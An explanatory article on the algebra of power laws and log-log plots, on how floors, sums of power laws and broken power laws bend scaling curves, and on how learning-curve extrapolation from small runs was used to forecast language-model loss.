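# Why power laws are straight lines on log-log plots, and how that made AI scaling predictable

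## Why does a power law become a straight line when both axes are logarithmic?

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, written y = a·x^k, where the coefficient a and the exponent k are constants. For example, the area of a square is its side length to the power 2, and the gravitational pull between two bodies is proportional to the distance between them to the power −2. Scientists and engineers usually draw power laws on a log-log plot, a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, because every power law appears there as a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

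The same kind of plot has become a standard way to show progress in artificial intelligence. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the error of language models falls along nearly straight lines on log-log plots as model size, training data and computing power increase. Some of those trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest value in the range was more than ten million times the smallest. People are tempted to extend a line that long, and the algebra behind the plot determines what the extended line would mean.

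### Logarithms and logarithmic axes

The base-ten logarithm of a number, which most logarithmic graphs use, is the power of ten that gives that number. Since 10³ is 1,000, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 1 is 0, and that of 0.01 is −2. Numbers between these powers of ten have fractional logarithms, so log 2 is about 0.301 and log 3.16 is about 0.5. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or a decade along an axis, so a logarithm is a count of orders of magnitude.

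The derivation below needs only two rules. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, log(u·v) = log u + log v, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. The logarithm of a power is the exponent times the logarithm, log(x^k) = k·log x. For a whole number k, the second rule comes from applying the first repeatedly, and it also holds for fractional and negative k.

A logarithmic axis places each number at a distance given by its logarithm, so equal distances represent equal ratios instead of the equal differences shown on an ordinary axis. The stretch from 1 to 10 is as long as the stretch from 10 to 100, or from one million to ten million, and a doubling always takes up about 30% of that length. The axis has no zero, because moving left or down by that length only divides by ten again. The bottom edge of a log-log plot is therefore always a positive number, even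 if it looks like zero.

### From the formula to the line, and back again

Take the logarithm of both sides of y = a·x^k and apply the two rules:

log y = log(a·x^k) = log a + log(x^k) = log a + k·log x

If we write Y for log y and X for log x, which are the distances the plot uses, the equation becomes Y = log a + k·X. This is a straight line with slope k and intercept log a (the height at X = 0).

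The intercept is the line's height at X = 0, which corresponds to x = 1 (there is no x = 0 on a logarithmic axis). *Scaling Laws*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, uses y = 5x³ as an example in a review question. On log-log axes, this line passes through y = 5 at x = 1 and rises three decades for every decade across, reaching 5,000 at x = 10. Many published plots start far from x = 1, so the line's height at the left edge is not a. The choice of base doesn't affect the slope, because changing the base rescales both axes by the same factor.

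The argument also runs backward. Suppose a curve is exactly straight on log-log axes, with slope m and intercept b, so that log y = b + m·log x. Raising ten to the power of each side gives y = 10^b · x^m. That is a power law with a = 10^b and k = m, and no other function can produce the line. (A horizontal line is the case k = 0, where y does not depend on x at all.)

Two points are therefore enough to recover the exponent of an exact power law:

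k = log(y₂/y₁) / log(x₂/x₁)

Jupiter, for instance, is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes about 11.9 years to orbit it. Dividing log 11.9 by log 5.2 gives 1.5, the exponent in Kepler's third law. The proof applies only to exactly straight lines. Measurements scatter, and many other functions look nearly straight over a short range, so points that seem to fall on a line are weaker evidence of a power law than the algebra might suggest.

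Engineers used this property long before anyone used it to study data. The French engineer Léon Lalanne made what was probably the first log-log plot, a printed calculating chart that the Academy of Sciences in Paris approved in September 1843. Busser and Tournès (2012), in *Abaques et nomogrammes de multiplication*, explain that an earlier chart by Pouchet showed each product as a hyperbola, and that Lalanne's logarithmic graduations turned the hyperbolas into straight lines. All pairs of numbers whose product is 6, for example, satisfy y = 6·x^(−1), a power law with exponent −1, so they lie on a straight line by the derivation above. *The First Log-Log Plot* (2024) rebuilds the chart and adds a line of slope one half for finding square roots, which gives about 8.8 for the root of 77 (the true value is 8.775). Ready-ruled paper was sold commercially only later. Terman (1976), in *William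 Frederick Durand*, credits Durand, an American engineer, with introducing it around 1892 or 1893 and thinks he was apparently the first to have the idea, but Lalanne's chart was about fifty years older.

### Which function is straight on which axes

People sometimes confuse log-log plots with semi-log plots, which have a logarithmic scale on one axis, usually the vertical one, and an ordinary scale on the other. The table below evaluates a linear function, an exponential function and a power law at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and gives the slopes of the three segments between neighbouring points. Where the three slopes agree, the points lie on a straight line.

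| Function | y at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 | Slopes, linear axes | Slopes, semi-log axes (log y) | Slopes, log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, y = x + 1 | 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.18, 0.11, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.74, 0.85 |
| Exponential, y = 2^x | 2, 4, 16, 256 | 2, 6, 60 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Power law, y = x² | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 3, 6, 12 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 | 2, 2, 2 |

Linear functions, exponential functions and power laws are each straight on one kind of axes and curved on the other two, except for lines through the origin. An exponential function multiplies y by a fixed factor whenever x grows by a fixed *amount*, so it is straight when only the y-axis is logarithmic. A power law multiplies y by a fixed factor whenever x grows by a fixed *factor*, so it is straight when both axes are logarithmic. A line through the origin, such as y = 2x, is also a power law with exponent 1, so it is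 straight on both linear and log-log axes. The line y = x + 1 is curved on log-log axes because of the added 1.

The reverse semi-log plot, with a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one, is common in AI. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) discusses one from OpenAI's release of its o1 model, which plots accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems against computing power. A straight line on this kind of plot shows logarithmic growth, rather than a power law or an exponential. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of percentage points, which can't continue once accuracy reaches 100%. Two charts can therefore both show "a straight line against compute" but describe different functions, and the only way to tell them apart is by the labels on the vertical axis.

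### What the slope means

The slope of a line on a log-log plot is the percentage change in y for each one percent change in x. This follows from calculus: a small change in log y is proportional to dy/y, the relative change in y, and likewise for x, so

k = d(log y) / d(log x) = (dy/y) / (dx/x)

Economists call this ratio an elasticity. With k = 2, one percent more x gives about two percent more y. With k = −0.076, a value that appears in language model scaling, one percent more x lowers y by about 0.076%. A function that is not a power law also has a slope of this kind at every point, called its local slope, but the slope changes from point to point, so the log-log plot bends.

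The percentage rule is an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. Doubling x is a 100% increase, so at k = −0.076 the rule gives a fall of 7.6%. For an exact answer, we raise the factor to the power k. Here 2^(−0.076) is about 0.95, a fall of roughly 5%. This method works for any factor and from any starting point on the line.

The slope has to be calculated from the numbers on the axes, not judged from the angle of the drawn line, because plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the frame. A factor of ten may take up two centimetres on the horizontal axis and twenty on the vertical. Forethought makes this complaint about the best-known plots in AI, where the lines run from one corner to the opposite one. If a factor of ten took up the same length on both axes, a line with exponent −0.05 would drop one centimetre over a width of twenty, an angle of less than three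 degrees.

### The quantities on the axes in AI

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, while a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token.

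The horizontal axis can show any of three measures of scale. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that are set during training. Data size, D, is the number of tokens in the training data. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Studies of other network designs, such as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), also use these measures.

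Compute can be estimated from the other two with a rule of thumb. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass used to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6·N·D. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained once through 23 billion tokens, would need about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Those are the largest model and dataset sizes in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, which went down to 768 parameters and 22 million tokens.

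They fitted one power law for each measure of scale, valid when the other two are not holding the model back. The one for parameters is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

This is y = a·x^k in another form. Multiplying it out gives L ≈ 11.5 · N^(−0.076), so the exponent is −0.076 and the line falls. When loss falls, researchers usually write the exponent as −α and quote the positive number α. The constant N_c is the model size at which the line would reach a loss of 1 nat, far larger than any model in the study. At 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats. The corresponding α for data is 0.095. For compute it is 0.050, provided that each compute budget is used to train a model of the best size for that budget.

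### A change of units moves the line and keeps its slope

Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many other authors count in plain FLOP, so compute figures for the same training run can look very different from paper to paper.

Changing the units does not change the exponent. Let x′ = c·x be the same quantity in new units. Then y = a·(x′/c)^k = (a·c^(−k))·x′^k, which has a new constant in front and the same k. On the plot, the whole line shifts sideways by log c. Going from PF-days to FLOP shifts the compute line about 19.9 decades to the right. Its constant changes from 3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days to about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and α remains 0.050. Converting the loss from nats to bits multiplies it by 1.44, which raises the line by 0.16 of a decade without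 changing its slope.

So a scaling law's exponent can be compared across papers that use different units, while the constant in front mostly reflects the choice of units. Kaplan and colleagues say their own constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens.

The result holds only for multiplication by a fixed factor. Adding a constant to x or y bends the line, as y = x + 1 did in the table above. Changing what one counts has a similar effect. When Kaplan and colleagues counted N, they left out the embedding parameters, which form a lookup table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Models with different numbers of layers fell on separate curves when this table was included, but on a single trend when it was excluded. The embedding table makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so including it does not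 multiply every N by the same factor.

### What a small exponent costs

The exponents for language models are small, and the effect of a small exponent is hard to guess. If y falls as x^(−α), then multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10^(−α). Halving y requires multiplying x by a factor r such that r^(−α) = 1/2, so r = 2^(1/α).

| α | Where it occurs | y after ten times more x | Growth in x needed to halve y |
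|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Loss against compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 89% of its old value | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 0.076 | Loss against parameters (Kaplan and colleagues) | 84% | about 9,100-fold |
| 0.095 | Loss against data (Kaplan and colleagues) | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
| 0.5 | Random error of an average against the number of measurements | 32% | 4-fold |
| 1 | Simple inverse proportion | 10% | 2-fold |

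The sampling error of an opinion poll follows the fourth row. Halving it takes four times as many interviews, which statisticians already consider slow. At α = 0.05, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, and even a 10% cut takes about eight times as much compute.

Forethought reads two points off the published compute plot, a loss of 6 at 10⁻⁷ PF-days and a loss of 3 at 10⁻¹. The two-point formula then gives log(1/2)/log(10⁶) = −0.301/6, or −0.050, which is the fitted exponent. With each tenfold increase in compute between those points, the loss falls roughly from 6.0 to 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0. The first step lowers the loss by 0.65 and the last by 0.37, although the last adds 100,000 times as much compute. The improvement from one more unit of compute is proportional to C^(−1.05), so it shrinks about elevenfold with each tenfold increase in compute.

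On log-log axes, the seven points are evenly spaced along a straight line. On ordinary axes, they form a curve that drops sharply at the left edge and then runs almost flat, with nearly all of the fall, from 6.0 to 3.4, in the first tenth of the compute axis. A straight falling line on a log-log plot therefore shows steeply diminishing returns, even though it can look like steady progress. Its straightness means only that each further halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor. At α = 0.05, two halvings would take a trillion times the original compute, if the line continued that far.

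How discouraging this is depends on how one measures accuracy. Forethought defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, which inverts the exponents, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on using one over the loss as the measure. The loss is itself a logarithm, so a fall from 6 nats to 3 raises the typical probability of the right token from about 0.25% to about 5%. That is a twentyfold gain in probability but only a doubling of accuracy as Forethought defines it. Neither measure gives the practical value of the model, and Forethought accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster with resources than the technical measures do.

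Developers also had room to increase compute a great deal. According to Forethought, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by about 19%, and the results were visibly better each time. A logarithmic axis suits this kind of growth because it shows equal multiples as equal distances, though the absolute amounts appear only in the axis labels.

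## What does it mean when the line bends?

Measured curves are rarely exactly straight on log-log axes. Some bend so gently that a fitted line looks right across all the data, and the bend matters only when someone extends the line beyond the data. The direction of the bend then determines whether the forecast is too high or too low.

### Local slope and curvature

For a curve y = f(x), the local slope defined earlier works out as

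s(x) = d(log y) / d(log x) = x·f′(x) / f(x)

If the slope s increases from left to right, the curve on the log-log plot is convex, like a bowl. If s decreases, the curve is concave, like an arch. On ordinary axes, every falling power law is convex, even though it is straight on a log-log plot.

When loss is falling, its slope is negative, so a change from −0.25 to −0.12 is an increase, which makes the curve convex. A tenfold increase in x lowers the loss by 44% at the first slope but only 24% at the second, so the gains are slowing relative to a straight line. If the slope instead goes from −0.05 to −0.20, the curve is concave and the gains speed up, from 11% per tenfold increase to 37%.

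For a quantity that rises, the same shapes have the opposite meaning. Suppose a model scores 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on a test as its compute grows tenfold each time. The slopes between neighbouring points are log(20/10) = 0.30, then 0.18, then 0.12. They decrease, so the curve is concave and progress is slowing relative to the line. A power law through the first two points would predict 40% at the third and 80% at the fourth. The function y = x + 1 is convex and speeds up, since its slopes grew from 0.58 to 0.85 in the earlier table.

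A straight line extended to the right ends up below the curve if the curve is convex and above it if the curve is concave. A forecast that is too low is optimistic for a loss and pessimistic for a test score.

Gentle bends are hard to see in real data because measurement noise changes the slope between points. If two losses are measured one doubling of compute apart, and one is 0.5% too high and the other 0.5% too low, the slope between them is off by about 0.014. That is more than a quarter of the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. If the points are a factor of 100 apart, the error shrinks to about 0.002.

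### Common causes of a bend

| Curve | Local slope | Shape | A line extended to the right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, e^(−x/τ) | −x/τ | concave | too high |
| Logarithm, ln x (for x above 1) | 1/ln x | concave | too high |
| Log-normal curve | −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ² | concave | too high |
| Falling power law that starts from a ceiling M | −c·(1 − y/M) | concave | too high |
| Falling power law above a floor E | −α·(y − E)/y | convex | too low |
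| Sum of power laws with positive coefficients | average of the exponents | convex | too low |

Exponential decay bends quickly on a log-log plot, with a slope of −0.1 at x = τ/10, −1 at x = τ and −10 at x = 10τ. The test scores above follow a logarithm, which bends more slowly as x increases.

A log-normal curve is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On log-log axes it is a parabola that opens downward, and its slope drops by 2.3/σ² each time the quantity grows tenfold. With σ = 4 the drop is only 0.14, so part of a wide log-normal curve can easily look straight.

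Ceilings occur because an untrained model can only guess. Its error rate stays near M, the rate for random guessing, until training begins to have an effect. The curve then bends down toward its steady slope of −c.

### Why a sum of power laws can only bend upward

The last row of the table needs a proof, and the floor is a special case of it. Take a sum of m power laws,

y = a₁·x^(k₁) + a₂·x^(k₂) + … + a_m·x^(k_m)

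with every coefficient positive. Write X for ln x and bᵢ for ln aᵢ. Each term then equals e^(bᵢ + kᵢX), and the height on the plot is

Y = ln y = ln( e^(b₁ + k₁X) + … + e^(b_m + k_mX) )

On a log-log plot, the height of a sum of m power laws comes from exponentiating the heights of m straight lines, one for each power law, adding the results and taking the logarithm. Mathematicians call this operation log-sum-exp. The resulting curve is never below the highest line and never more than ln m above it, so it follows whichever line is highest and bends smoothly where the highest line changes.

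To prove that it is convex, differentiate Y with respect to X. The local slope is

s = w₁k₁ + … + w_mk_m, where wᵢ = aᵢ·x^(kᵢ) / y

Each wᵢ is the share of y that term i contributes, so the local slope is an average of the exponents, weighted by those shares. The shares change with X at the rate wᵢ·(kᵢ − s). Differentiating once more gives

ds/dX = w₁·(k₁ − s)² + … + w_m·(k_m − s)²

On a log-log plot, the slope of a sum of positive power-law terms is the average of their exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As x grows, the terms with larger exponents make up more of the total and raise the average. The slope's rate of change is the variance of the exponents under the same weights. A variance is never negative, so the slope never decreases, and the curve is convex. It is straight only if all the exponents are the same.

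A sum of power laws with different exponents always makes a convex curve on a log-log plot. Adding a constant floor to a falling power law therefore bends the line, because the floor is a power law with exponent 0. Averaging a loss over several kinds of text also bends it, if each kind follows a power law with its own exponent.

Engineers call such sums posynomials, and *Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models for convex and log-log-convex data* (2018) traces the general result to Kingman. The result is useful in optimisation. Agrawal, Diamond and Boyd (2018), in *Disciplined Geometric Programming*, describe software for problems that are not convex as written but become convex when every variable and function is replaced by its logarithm.

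The coefficients must be positive, because with a negative coefficient the shares no longer act as weights in an average, and the curve can bend downward.

### What a floor does to the slope

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model would have some loss. This floor, E, is the irreducible loss, and the remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. Consider an invented example with a floor of 2:

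L = 2 + 10·x^(−0.3)

Differentiating gives a local slope of −0.3·(L − 2)/L, which is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. At x = 1 the loss is 12, of which 10 is reducible, so the slope is −0.25. Although the exponent stays at −0.3, the slope flattens to −0.116 at x = 10³ and −0.022 at x = 10⁶, where the floor makes up 93% of the loss.

Suppose a researcher has measured the loss only at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and found 12.00, 7.01, 4.51 and 3.26. The best-fitting straight line on log-log axes has a slope of −0.189 and passes within 6% of every point. At x = 10,000, the line predicts a loss of 2.00, but the true value is 2.63. At x = 10⁶, it predicts 0.84, which is less than half the floor.

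For any falling loss with a floor, this error always makes the straight line too optimistic beyond the data. A least-squares line crosses a convex curve twice within the range of the data, so the curve is above the line at both ends, and the gap keeps growing beyond them. Fitting only the latest points reduces the error but does not remove it. A line drawn from x = 10³ with the local slope at that point, −0.116, gives a loss of 1.46 at x = 10⁶, where the true loss is 2.16.

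Subtracting the floor before plotting straightens the curve if the floor is correct. The table compares the correct floor with two that are 5% off.

| x | L | Slope of L | Slope of L − 2 | Slope of L − 1.9 | Slope of L − 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | −0.250 | −0.300 | −0.297 | −0.303 |
| 10³ | 3.26 | −0.116 | −0.300 | −0.278 | −0.326 |
| 10⁶ | 2.16 | −0.022 | −0.300 | −0.184 | −0.813 |

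If we subtract too little, a floor of 0.1 remains and the curve still bends upward. Subtracting too much leaves a constant of −0.1, which bends the curve downward ever more steeply. Near x = 4.6 million, L − 2.1 reaches zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Either mistake would be hard to notice up to x = 10³.

By the same algebra, researchers who leave the floor out of a fit underestimate the exponent. They measure roughly the local slope of L, which is the true exponent multiplied by (L − E)/L. When the floor makes up half of the loss, the fitted exponent is about half the true one.

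Language models are in this range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that fits that leave out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. They refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of language models trained on 300 billion tokens. Including the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and cut the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They conclude that a loss that follows a power law plus a floor should look curved on a log-log plot. They also warn that plotting L − E requires a very accurate value of E, which researchers often can't get without fitting the curve first.

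Published exponents may disagree partly because some fits include a floor and others don't. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted a loss formula with a floor of 1.69 nats and an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. That is more than four times the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues, who had no floor. But with unlimited data, the local slope of the Hoffmann formula is about −0.11 at 100 million parameters and −0.06 at one billion, and the Kaplan slope of −0.076 lies between them.

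### Curvature in the compute-optimal frontier

The compute-optimal frontier is the lowest loss developers can reach at each amount of compute with the best choice of model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one analysis, they took 1,500 compute values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and found which run had the lowest loss at each.

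An appendix to their paper reports that these frontier points do not lie on one straight line. They fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of the points, and found that very small models give different projections from larger ones. In the main text, they call the curvature slight and give it as a reason for including large models. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million. A floor would produce this kind of bend, because it flattens the frontier as compute grows.

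The paper reports a second bend, in the best model size for each compute budget. The best size rises with compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues saw some concavity in its logarithm at high budgets. It therefore grows more slowly than a straight line predicts, and they say they may still be overestimating how large the biggest models should be. They left both bends out of their forecasts and used straight lines for the best model size.

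A small difference in slope leads to a large difference in predictions when the line is extended far enough. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for the best model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For a model with 400 million parameters, the methods with the highest and lowest exponents give similar compute budgets, 1.9 × 10¹⁹ and 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, far beyond their data, the budgets are 1.3 × 10²⁸ and 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a 6.6-fold difference.

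"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes its lowest exponent to the concavity, because the third method gave more weight to the runs with the most compute. This is weak evidence of curvature, because Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.513 when they refitted the same formula to data recovered from the paper, leaving out five outliers. The separate lines fitted to each third of the frontier are better evidence, because they do not depend on that formula fit.

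### Broken power laws

A floor produces one gradual bend in one direction. Some learning curves bend more than once, or downward, or suddenly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves, adapted from one that astrophysicists use. It joins several power-law stretches with smooth bends, which they call breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · … · (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ)

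- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows without end. For a loss it is the floor.
- b sets the height of the first stretch, and −c₀ is its slope.
- n is the number of breaks. With n = 0 the formula is an ordinary power law plus a floor.
- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the amount by which the slope drops at that break.
- fᵢ sets how gradual the break is. A small value gives a sharp corner.

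Each bracket works like a switch. When x is far below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the 1 is negligible, f cancels out of the exponents, and the bracket becomes (x/d)^(−c), which multiplies the first power law by another. At x = d, exactly half of the change in slope has happened.

For example, let c₀ = 0.05, c₁ = 0.15 and d₁ = 10⁶. With the limit a subtracted, the slope is −0.05 when x is well below 10⁶, −0.125 at 10⁶ and −0.20 well above it. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 81 if f = 1 and about 1.6 if f = 0.1.

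A positive c bends the curve downward, and a negative c bends it upward. If c is negative enough, the curve stops falling and rises for a while. This lets the formula describe double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or dataset grows. A power law plus a floor can't describe this because it only moves in one direction.

With enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues tested it on larger dataset sizes that they had kept out of the fit. Their error measure is the root mean square of ln(actual/predicted), so a value of 0.05 means a typical error of about 5%. They compared their formula with four simpler ones, including a plain power law and a power law with a floor. The broken form had the lowest error on 69% of 72 image-classification cases and on 75% of 20 language cases.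 The next best formula did so on 14% and 10%.

The improvement varied a lot. In one case, where a network had to recognise ImageNet photographs after seeing ten examples of each class, both power laws were off by 0.127 and the broken form by 0.007. In another, on the image collection Caltech101, the broken form did worse, with an error of 0.204 against 0.135. Caballero and colleagues think the fitted data in such cases ended near or before a break, with too few points to tell a real bend from noise.

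Most of the improvement in forecasting language-model loss came from adding a floor to the plain power law. Across the benchmark's five such curves, the floor cut the error by a factor of about 10 to 22. For the largest model, the error fell from 0.0171 to 0.0017. Adding breaks lowered it further to 0.0010, but made the forecast slightly worse for the smallest model. Breaks are more useful for test scores and error rates than for loss.

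No formula can locate a break that doesn't yet show in the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The error suddenly starts to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve only after including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to about 415, practically at the break. If another sharp break lies well beyond the largest run, they know of no way to predict the curve after it.

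### The unified form and a later test

The broken power law has one input. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that covers several at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. With a logarithmic axis for each quantity, the straight stretches become flat planes and the breaks become creases between them. Further terms set a separate limit for each input that might be in short supply. Others describe the ceiling set by random guessing and the harm done by overfitting or too high a learning rate.

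The formula relies in part on the convexity result above. A sum of two power laws is a special case of a break in which the slope can only increase, and the size of the increase determines how sharp the bend is. Caballero and colleagues observed that curves that turn from falling to rising always seem to have this restricted shape, so they wrote those parts of the formula as sums. They let the sharpness vary freely elsewhere.

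The unified form gave the best extrapolation on 61% of 23 image cases and 89% of 9 language cases. The runners-up were simplified versions of the same formula. On loss data from Hoffmann and colleagues, the unified form's error was 0.0038, compared with 0.0172 for the formula with a floor and two power-law terms. Like the broken form, it can predict the curve beyond a break only if the fitted points come close to that break.

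Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) have since tested both forms on new data in the robotics paper *RoboJEPA*. They trained networks to predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. They fitted four formulas to the compute-optimal frontier of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against models with 4 and 8 billion.

| Formula | Error on real-robot data (×10⁻³) | Error on simulated data (×10⁻³) |
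|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law with a floor | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken form, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified form, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The broken form did better than the ordinary power law on both datasets, but the unified form did worse than the power law on simulated data. The best form was L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), which has only four constants and an exponent that changes steadily with compute. Zholus and colleagues chose it because it did best on the held-out models, so its low errors are partly a result of that choice.

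Without the floor, this formula is a downward-opening parabola on log-log axes, the same shape as a log-normal curve, and its local slope is α − 2γ·ln C. The constants fitted to the real-robot data give a slope of about −0.14 at the study's smallest budget, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and −0.53 at its largest, 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. The reducible error falls faster and faster, but the total error flattens out because nearly all of what remains is the floor. Below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same constants give a positive slope, which would mean that more compute makes the predictions worse, so the parabola can't be right far outside the range of the data.

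## How did straight lines let developers predict AI models before training them?

Long before large language models existed, researchers used learning curves from small training runs to predict the results of large ones. A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Small runs are enough to measure the early part of the curve, and anyone who knows the curve's shape can then estimate the rest without doing the large runs.

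### Early learning curves

*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) came from AT&T Bell Laboratories and dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Training every candidate on a full database took too much computing time. The paper proposed a way to predict how good each classifier would be after full training, so that only the most promising had to be trained on all the data. The prediction depends on two quantities named in the paper's subtitle: the asymptotic value of the error, which is the floor of the curve, and its rate of convergence, which is the exponent.

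Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured learning curves for neural networks on a large scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion, they searched for the network size with the lowest error. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many graphics chips.

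The errors fell along straight lines on log-log plots in all four fields. Nearly all the measured slopes were much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that earlier theory had mostly predicted.

| Task | Exponent for data | Growth in data needed to halve the error or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | about 39,000-fold |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | about 1,600-fold |
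| Translating German to English | −0.128 | about 225-fold |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | about 10-fold |
| Classifying photographs | −0.309 | about 9-fold |

The exponent depends on both the task and how errors are counted. In the last row, a photograph counts as wrong unless the network's first guess is right. When Hestness and colleagues accepted any of the network's top five guesses, the exponent for the same photographs was −0.488.

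They divided a full learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this lasted until there were roughly 25 images per class. Next comes the power-law region, where the line is straight. Finally, in the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens toward its minimum error. They had seen this last region only in toy problems, not in any of their real applications.

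A straight-line forecast works only in the power-law region, and a network that is too small leaves that region early. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. The straight stretch lasted longer when Hestness and colleagues increased the network's size along with the amount of data. Later forecasts therefore usually follow the best model at each scale instead of one fixed model.

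Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design moved the line down without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had the same exponent to within about 1%. If lines are parallel, the design that wins on a small dataset also wins on a large one, so developers could compare designs cheaply. A departure from the line was informative too. When their language models drifted above it on the larger portions, they took this as a sign of poor settings, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. (The batch size is the amount of data a network processes between adjustments of its parameters, and the learning rate sets how large each adjustment is.)

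Most of this evidence concerned how well lines fitted points that were already on the plot. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, tested the extrapolation itself. They varied the size of the network, m, and the amount of data, n, together, and built their formula around

error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where c is a floor. A further factor bends the curve toward the random-guessing level when the network or dataset is very small. For each of nine datasets they trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of m and n, with at most six constants to fit.

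In one test they fitted the formula only to networks with up to 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the data. They then predicted the errors of all the larger combinations of network and dataset, the biggest of which needed about 128 times as much compute as the biggest run in the fit. On ImageNet the predictions differed from the measured error by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average difference was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

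The average errors slightly understate how far the predictions missed, because predictions that were too high cancel those that were too low. Combining each average with its standard deviation gives a typical miss of about 6.5% for ImageNet and 1.8% for WikiText-103. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that extrapolation failed when the small networks did little better than guessing, or when there were fewer measurements than constants to fit.

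### Kaplan's lines for language models

Kaplan and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, the network design that most language models use, and covered a far wider range of sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained the models on text from 20 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Each of their three main lines came from a different kind of experiment.

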